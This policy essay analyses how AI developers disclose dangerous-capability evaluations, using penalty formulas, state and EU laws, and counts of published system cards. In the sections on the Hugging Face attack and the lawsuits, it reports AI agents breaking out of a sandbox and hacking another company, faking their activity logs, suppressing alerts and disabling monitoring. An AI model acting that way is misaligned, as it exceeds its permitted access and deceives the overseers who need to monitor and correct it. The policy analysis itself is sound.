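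Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results of evaluators' access useful. A company can truthfully announce that six evaluators spent four months in its offices without telling readers anything about its models. Readers would learn more from a statement of what the evaluators examined, what they asked for and didn't get, and what they found. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to part of this by allowing Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there.

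### Staff who speak up

Employees already know much of what auditors would have to discover, such as which models exist, which tests the company ran and whether a manager asked for an easier one. They can therefore reveal every type of breach, including the two that leave no public trace. But one person may have seen only part of the work, or have a grudge, so auditors would do better to use an accusation to decide where to look than to treat it as proof.

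Employees will report only if they expect to keep their jobs, and a recent dispute at OpenAI may have weakened that expectation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company dismissed three safety staff around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. The three wrote in a joint letter that current staff were afraid to speak.

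OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Whoever is right, employees who see a colleague lose a job after working closely with auditors, and don't know why, will probably be more careful about what they tell auditors.

California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. At the highest of their assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues would also pay bounties to people who disclose unaccounted-for computing power.

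### Government evaluators

State bodies can test for some dangers that private evaluators can't safely handle. UK AISI cites its national security expertise and the value of repeating evaluations over time. AISI and its American counterpart have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Still, Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do the work while governments set the rules and punish negligent audits.

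A government's tests also depend on its time and powers. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese-language news report by 李, summarises a letter to the US administration from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal. The senators say a draft policy in May 2026 would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing by selected users, and would have let the government block a model. Citing press reports, they say executives of several AI companies objected. The executive order in June made testing voluntary, with a 30-day window.

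Thirty days is about as long as the shortest audits in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, and audits that short can't be relied on to find abilities that need skilled elicitation. The two senators also asked which abilities the government tests for, which benchmarks it uses, and what it does when a model fails. Since senators had to ask for this information, other developers are unlikely to know whether a rival has passed.

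### Whether there is anything to audit against

Auditors need a standard, and Cotra doubts that one exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned in training to do well on the benchmark. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the result publicly. Cotra would prefer that evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

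The objection has less force for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can check that the company ran the test it described, on the version it named, and reported all the results, without knowing what score makes a model dangerous. Whether the testers tried hard enough, or the scores justify the company's conclusion, is a matter of judgement, and there the immaturity of the science is a real problem. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether the elicitation was serious. Until auditors have a shared standard, f can't be very low.

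*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more basic complaint that such regimes let companies carry on until somebody else shows that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. It quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. A disclosure norm is open to the same criticism, because it makes the developer do the testing but leaves outsiders to prove that the testing was poor. Adverse inferences would shift some of that burden back to the developer.

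If investigators publish their methods and evidence, other scientists could repeat the work, argue about it and gradually agree on standards for a serious test. Cotra favours publication for other reasons too.

If evaluators published everything, a developer could train its next model on the questions and obtain a meaningless score. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run tests where the company can't watch. Evaluators could publish their methods and past results but hold back a fresh set of questions for each new model. In biology they would also have to hold back much of the evidence, so a shared standard will probably take longer to form there than for hacking.

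## Penalties and whether anyone has reason to apply them

Monitoring changes a developer's incentives only if the developer loses something when others discover a breach. How much it must lose depends on what it gains from the breach and on how well monitors can tell a breach from an honest mistake.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a developer pays a penalty, F, whenever others judge it to be in breach. With a detection probability of q and a false-alarm probability of f, a breach adds (q − f)F to its expected costs. Where the compliance advantage, A(k), is negative, disclosing becomes a best response if

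(q − f)F ≥ −A(k).

In the earlier example of nine equal developers, where the harm from silence (s) is 3, each developer would gain by withholding even if all the others disclosed. The table gives the smallest penalty that would change this when f is 0.1.

| Others disclosing | Shortfall, −A(k) | F needed if q = 0.5 | F needed if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
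| 6 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 |

If q is 0.5, a penalty of 2.5 keeps all nine developers disclosing, but only while nobody holds out. If one developer holds out, keeping the others disclosing takes a penalty of 4.4, and if two hold out, it takes 6.25. Under Calvert's adherence requirement, a norm has to survive holdouts, so it needs a penalty well above the minimum for universal disclosure.

Raising F to make up for poor detection hurts honest developers. With q at 0.2 and F at 25, an honest developer expects to lose 2.5 per release to false alarms. That is more than half of the 4 that universal disclosure was worth to each developer in the pledge example. Halving f to 0.05 would reduce the necessary penalty to 16.7 and an honest developer's expected loss to about 0.8.

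A fine is a single payment, whereas customers may distrust a company for years. Let V be what a developer loses in every period after others discover a breach. The expected loss is

q × V × (δ + δ² + …) = qVδ/(1 − δ).

With q = 0.5 and V = 1, this is 4.5 when the discount factor, δ, is 0.9, which more than covers a shortfall of 2.5, but only 0.75 when δ is 0.6. The lowest δ that covers the shortfall is about 0.83, or 0.86 after allowing for false alarms at f = 0.1.

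A company can have a low δ without being short-sighted. Suppose a developer would normally use a δ of 0.9 but sees a one-in-three chance, before each new release, that some company will win the race and make customers' distrust irrelevant. Its effective δ is 0.9 × ⅔, or 0.6. Developers that expect the race to end soon are therefore hard to deter with later losses, including fines, because courts are slow. If a fine arrives three periods after the breach, a developer with a δ of 0.6 discounts it to about a fifth of its face value, and the 6.25 in the table becomes 29.

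A permanent loss also gives an offending company no reason to make amends, because the company loses V whatever it does next. If δ is 0.9, a loss that ended after eight periods would still cover the shortfall, and the company would have something to gain by reporting properly again.

### Who might punish, and why

Rival developers understand one another's work better than most outsiders do, and they can gain business when a competitor is disgraced. But a company that accuses another of weak testing invites questions about its own tests. The easiest penalty for it to apply is withholding its own results, which also hurts the public. The price wars in Green and Porter's cartel, by contrast, benefit customers by temporarily lowering prices. If one of nine companies hides its results, outsiders still have eight reports, but they lose those too if the other companies retaliate, just when the first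 has given them a reason to worry.

Customers can punish a single company without this side effect. A bank could demand full test results before signing a contract, and it has some reason to, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems might break into the bank's. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A bank that gives up the best model also takes the whole loss, even though everyone benefits if the developer becomes more honest.

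Investors care about concealment that could cost them money. US rules require a publicly traded company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. But an alarming biology result that never becomes public may not affect the share price, and an investor who learned of it privately might prefer it to stay private.

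Insurers have a better motive to apply penalties, because they pay for some of the harm. American nuclear plants insure one another through a mutual company that considers the industry's own safety ratings when it sets premiums. An AI insurer could charge more to a developer that withheld its test results. But it would have reason to do so only for harms it covered, and a sensible insurer would exclude or cap coverage of the catastrophes that these evaluations concern.

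That leaves governments, which can fine a company or stop it from selling a model. Several have written parts of the disclosure norm into law.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares it with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act.

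| Law | What a large developer must report | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results with each new model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Assessments of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
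| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours; ownership and contact details | Department of Financial Services | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Test results and risk assessments; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but it does not generally require any particular test. The developer therefore partly writes the rule that officials will enforce against it, and it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company that did no such assessment would have nothing to summarise, though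 it might be breaking its own framework.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects honest testers whose evaluation missed something. It also makes weak elicitation hard to prosecute, because a careless test and a deliberately easy one can both lead to a report that looks sincere. In the formula, the exemption lowers both f and q.

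An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that it would have required developers to disclose more about their testing and to undergo annual independent audits. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

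New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, bringing it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The laws still differ mainly in incident reporting and enforcement. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulator can also write detailed rules, whereas California's definitions change only if the legislature acts on recommendations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts the penalty for failing to comply with this requirement at up to $1,000 a day. Large developers pay fees that support the regulator's work, so it should have at least some money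 for enforcement.

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) describes it as the third law in what looks like a coordinated set. It shares the core obligations of the other two and, like them, carries civil penalties. It also requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required at the time. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, few companies are currently large enough for these laws to cover them. All three could lose force if federal policy challenges or overrides state rules.

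The EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can choose to sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out the details. Signatories must normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including the evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the European market. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

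The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
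- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for what their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Merken and Scarcella describe a further bill, narrower than these, that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Most of the confidential reporting under these laws does little to help developers monitor one another. California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. Unlike Calvert's director, the office has no duty to answer a rival's question. Even legislators may be poorly informed, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee,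 said at a hearing in August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company takes in roughly every eight minutes.

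If q is 0.5 and f is 0.1, a $1 million fine deters only a developer that would gain less than $400,000 from the breach. If publishing a bad result would cost Anthropic even 1 per cent of one day's revenue, it would lose $1.85 million by complying. A company can commit several violations at once, perhaps by omitting a result and making a misleading statement about it, but even ten maximum fines would total less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

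The European maximum is much higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or $2 billion if Anthropic kept selling at its third-quarter rate. However, the Act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would give a maximum fine of $168 million, less than the company now earns in a day. The maximum is therefore smallest relative to current revenue for the fastest-growing companies. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

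These comparisons understate what a company could lose by breaking the law. A public finding that it lied about a dangerous model could drive away customers, and the Commission's power to restrict sales is a bigger threat than its fines. There is also a reasonable case for starting with light duties. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A small fine may also be enough for a developer that already has good reasons to disclose, because the fine has little or no shortfall in incentive to make up.

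### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

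- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident. That left deception as the only possible ground for a report.

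KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower than that. It applies only to deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. METR's report, which came out after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which a regulator could plausibly call deception. The regulator would still have to decide whether the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives no method for measuring this.

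Later events may test the definition more directly. According to California, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the state never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, since officials could not investigate thousands of trivial reports. But the reporting gap is wider for capability evaluations than the Hugging Face case suggests, because an alarming score on a weapons test is not an incident. The state would learn of it only from the summary published at release or the periodic summary of risks from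 internal use.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, accepts that California needs more information about serious incidents but defends the basic design, in which companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The contributors' careers illustrate how small the pool of qualified checkers is. Since working on the paper, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Officials who may later want a job at a developer have a reason not to antagonize it.

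### What officials gain by enforcing the rules

Calvert's objection to treating rules as fixed applies to all these penalties, because an official has to choose to impose them. Let e be the chance that somebody does so once a breach is known. The condition becomes

e(q − f)F ≥ −A(k).

If officials act on one known breach in ten, the penalty of 6.25 in the first table must rise to 62.5.

An official's choice also depends on how much they value future benefits. Suppose bringing a case takes g in staff and political effort now, and yields a benefit of h in every later period because other developers behave better or voters approve. With the official's own δ, the case is worth bringing if hδ/(1 − δ) ≥ g. If g is 5 and h is 1, an official with a δ of 0.9 would bring the case, because the future benefits are worth 9. An official with a δ of 0.6, perhaps because an election is near, would value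 them at only 1.5 and would not bring it. The threat can therefore fail if either the developer or the official is too impatient.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and its own safety commitments, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could raise q by publicising what it saw as a breach, but it could not seek the fine itself.

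California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and is asking for $2,500 per violation, restitution and a court order. Boone adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state considers risky, which could cost far more than the fines. A group of 15 states is also asking the company for information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

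These cases suggest that elected prosecutors are likely to punish incidents more readily than poor reporting of evaluations. A break-in gets a great deal of press coverage. A lawsuit over the elicitation methods in a virology test would take as much work as one over a break-in but interest far fewer voters.

The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it falls on silence or on disclosure. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. When KQED wrote about the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. If governments pursue only the companies that report, the penalty makes disclosure less attractive and lowers A(k). However, the state's complaint is partly about concealment. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost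 control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and blog posts. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and has cooperated. A court penalty for the concealment alone would strengthen the incentive to disclose, but one that also covered the incidents would have a mixed effect.

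Some companies want stricter enforcement. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that has already disclosed its worst incident has less to lose from a broader reporting duty than a rival that has disclosed nothing, and it may gain if the rival has to disclose too.

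### The unpublished federal framework

The US government has the strongest penalty available, since it can keep a model off the market, but it has not published its rules for doing so. In a June executive order, President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for the 30-day government tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, was among those asking how the framework would work. The administration finalised it in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

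Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for records of the secret US AI evaluation framework and received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Some large companies have seen the rules, but the administration largely left out developers of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

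The framework is officially voluntary, but commentators from different political traditions doubt that it really is. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, after the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

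A large penalty under secret rules may do little to encourage disclosure. A developer that cannot find out what compliance means may reasonably think the difference between q and f is small. Other developers also learn nothing useful when the government delays a model, because they can't tell whether the company concealed a result, reported a frightening one or displeased someone in the White House. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this approach a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in individual companies.

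Secrecy lets officials act against one company and spare another without having to explain the difference. In Calvert's Theorem 4, honest players can resist a director who threatens to ruin their reputations, but a developer that needs permission to sell its main product is in a much weaker position to resist.

The government has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Publishing the test questions would spoil them, as it would for private evaluators, and might show attackers which abilities the government could not detect. An intelligence agency has a strong motive to find out what a model can do, so q for hacking abilities may be high, but it has much less reason to tell anyone else. The government could protect its tests and still publish which models the framework covers, what developers must submit and what happens if they do not.

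### Chemical plants and clinical trials

The chemical industry had a norm with hardly any penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. For years they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

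King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using toxicity-weighted data on the emissions that about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Companies chose whether to join, so neither comparison is as good as an experiment, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise alone made members cleaner.

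With F at zero, the promise gave a company no new reason to reduce its emissions. It may even have weakened an existing reason, because a member that did little could share the reputation of those that did more. The association had little to gain from expelling a company, and would have lost its fees and drawn attention to the programme's failures. An industry body for AI developers would have the same reasons not to expel members, and it would have far fewer of them, so losing one would matter more. Its failures would also be harder to detect. King and Lenox could compare the promises with emissions data that the law required, but no equivalent public record exists of what AI models can do.

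A large statutory penalty can also fail, as the reporting of clinical trials shows. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. A year's delay could cost $3.65 million, more than three times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

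In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of them, and on time for 41 per cent. Missed deadlines were easy to detect, since anyone can look up a registered trial and see that its results are overdue, but the FDA had not fined anybody. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, to Acceleron Pharma, which then submitted the missing results. In the formula, q was close to 1 and F was large, but e was close to zero.

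The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. One plausible reason is that drug companies need the FDA's goodwill for their next product.

The same agency has little trouble obtaining trial results when a company wants permission to sell a drug, because it will not approve the drug without them. A sponsor with an overdue report suffers no penalty unless officials act, but a company applying for approval cannot sell its product until they do, so it has a strong reason to send what they ask for. Schiff's MONITOR Act would put AI developers in that position before each release of an advanced model. Disclosure would then depend much less on a prosecutor's willingness to act, although officials under pressure from industry could still approve a model on weak evidence. Requiring approval before release also gives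 a government no leverage over a model that its developer never intends to sell.

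## Whether current disclosure meets Calvert's condition

If disclosure were an institution in Calvert's sense, an outsider should be able to observe three things. Nearly all developers would disclose. When one did not, many of the others would react, perhaps along with customers and officials. Developers would disclose partly because they expected that reaction, so their conduct would change if the reaction became more or less likely.

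A high rate of disclosure is by itself weak evidence that disclosure is an institution, since developers could also disclose for private reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially considers these two explanations equally likely. Suppose also that nearly universal disclosure has a 95 per cent chance of occurring if disclosure is an institution, and a 90 per cent chance if each developer has its own reasons. Seeing nearly universal disclosure should then raise the observer's confidence in an institution only from 50 to 51 per cent.

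Suppose that one developer skips a report. The chance that its rivals penalise it is 60 per cent if there is an institution and 5 per cent if there isn't. A penalty would raise the observer's confidence that there is an institution from 50 to 92 per cent, and no penalty would reduce it to about 30. The response to a lapse is therefore much better evidence than compliance, although there would be no lapses to observe if the norm worked perfectly.

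### How many developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the best recent count. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Its grading sheets list what each company has published about its flagship model.

| Published about the flagship model | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Results of biological and chemical tests | 5 |
| Results of hacking tests, as part of a risk assessment | 5 |
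| Results of tests of AI research ability | 4 |
| At least some elicitation methods | 5 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 |
| A controlled trial of how much the model helps people do harm | 0 |
| An independent review of the company's own evaluations | 0 |

The five companies that report results are all American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The four that do not are Mistral, which is French, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai did publish a hacking score for GLM-5, but to advertise the model's performance, not to assess its risks.

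Five out of nine is 56 per cent, which is too low to count as "nearly all". Among the American companies the rate is 100 per cent, at least for biology and hacking.

Each of the five disclosing companies sees only four of the eight others disclosing, whereas the tipping point in the earlier example of nine equal developers was seven. If the five are acting in their own interest, either A(4) is at least zero for each of them or they compare themselves with a smaller group. The smaller group seems plausible, since a bank choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI may not care what DeepSeek publishes.

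The index's grades are less useful than its counts. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. A C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The grades for information sharing were higher, from B+ for Anthropic to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral.

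Both sets of grades measure more than disclosure. The six indicators for risk assessment include whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. None of the ten indicators for information sharing directly measures whether the company has published its dangerous-capability results. One covers whether it answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute, an advocacy group, organised that statement itself. It acknowledges that it has to assume companies' reports are true.

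A second count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers nine Chinese developers and gives a much lower rate. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises it. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine (1.1 per cent) had such results published by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

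The 3.6 per cent is hard to interpret because most of those models were surely far from the frontier. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so a company that reported fully on one flagship every year, and on nothing else, would have a rate of about 6 per cent. "Safety results" can also include tests for offensive content, so the share of models with published results on weapons or hacking may be even lower. The share with results by launch is more informative, since only those nine models would comply with a norm of reporting by release. The index supports the general conclusion for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because it covered their flagships and found no dangerous-capability results.

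Chinese companies may test privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT mostly publishes its results without naming the models. A rival can't learn who has complied from anonymous results, though it could from the answers of Calvert's director.

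### How much the reports contain

These figures don't distinguish thin reports from thorough ones. Reed and colleagues examined the contents of three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored each chemical or biological benchmark against the STREAM criteria. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers scored independently, then all three resolved any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

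Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report even partly met the other seven. The reporting on a single benchmark usually met far fewer criteria than the three reports did between them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for a benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

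The companies also left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave the margin of error and no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three tests and to be roughly level with them on the rest. Readers of Google's own chart could see only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Geminis.

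The three reports differ more than they should if the companies were following a shared rule about what to report. This suggests that each company decided for itself, though reports might also differ this much under a new norm. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies had no common checklist to follow.

Reporting has probably improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed, and the 2026 grading sheets suggest the same about elicitation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives the number of attempts the model had at hacking challenges, the tools it could use, and the scores that experts with doctorates got on several biology tests. Google and Meta also describe tools and extra computing effort. But the Future of Life Institute did not score these reports against STREAM, so it is unclear how many of the seven previously unmet criteria the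 companies now meet.

Current disclosures still seem to fail at least one part of Calvert's condition. Under STREAM, a report should state what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and none of the 2025 reports did. The index's reviewers complained in 2026 that companies rarely set numerical thresholds.

Reporting has become worse in one respect. Controlled trials with people are now rarer, which a count of system cards would not show. OpenAI has not mentioned one since its GPT-5 system card. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. Google took part in a laboratory trial with novices that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to fund, but that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

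### What happened when developers fell short

The clearest case of a missing report is xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, though he said he had hesitated to comment on a competitor. Both spoke for themselves, and there is no public sign that either employer did anything further.

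The lapse does not seem to have hurt xAI much, at least with the US Defense Department. Five days after the launch, the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic and Google, though only Anthropic and Google had published reports on their models.

xAI did change course. It published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks late, and its card for Grok 4.1 in November came out on the day of the launch. The criticism may have caused this. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. It published a new risk management framework on the same day as the late card, which looks like preparation for the law as much as a response to two researchers. It is hard to separate the two explanations.

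Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after the public could start using the model on 25 March 2025. Google described the early release as experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul summit. Google denied this. The objections came mainly from politicians, journalists and campaigners, not from rival developers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic withheld a report in response. Google later published a separate report on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro. For the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it referred readers to that report for many of the details.

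OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not a frontier model. That could be a fair reading of the norm or a convenient one. Developers have never agreed which models need a report, so rivals would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken a rule.

In 2026, the problem has been omitted tests more than missing cards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, criticised Anthropic for running no controlled trial with people in its latest round of assessments. Anthropic then ran such trials for Opus 4.6, apparently in response, but not for Opus 4.7. Reviewers objected again in the summer. No other developer appears to have objected, perhaps because none had run a trial for its own flagship either. Developers may be gradually loosening a shared standard together. But these trials are slow and expensive, so each company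 could have decided independently to drop them.

Some outsiders objected to the timing of tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 had finished only after a period of broad internal use. In July, the reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. OpenAI later restricted internal work with GPT-6 Astra, but it is unclear whether it did so in response to the recommendation, since the model's hacking ability was reason enough.

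The publication of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, is a useful comparison. In 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led it to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. Public anger led xAI to publish its prompts and promise to keep them up to date, but when the institute checked in 2026, xAI had not updated them since December. Anthropic had been publishing its own prompts since 2024. The other seven companies in the index still published none.

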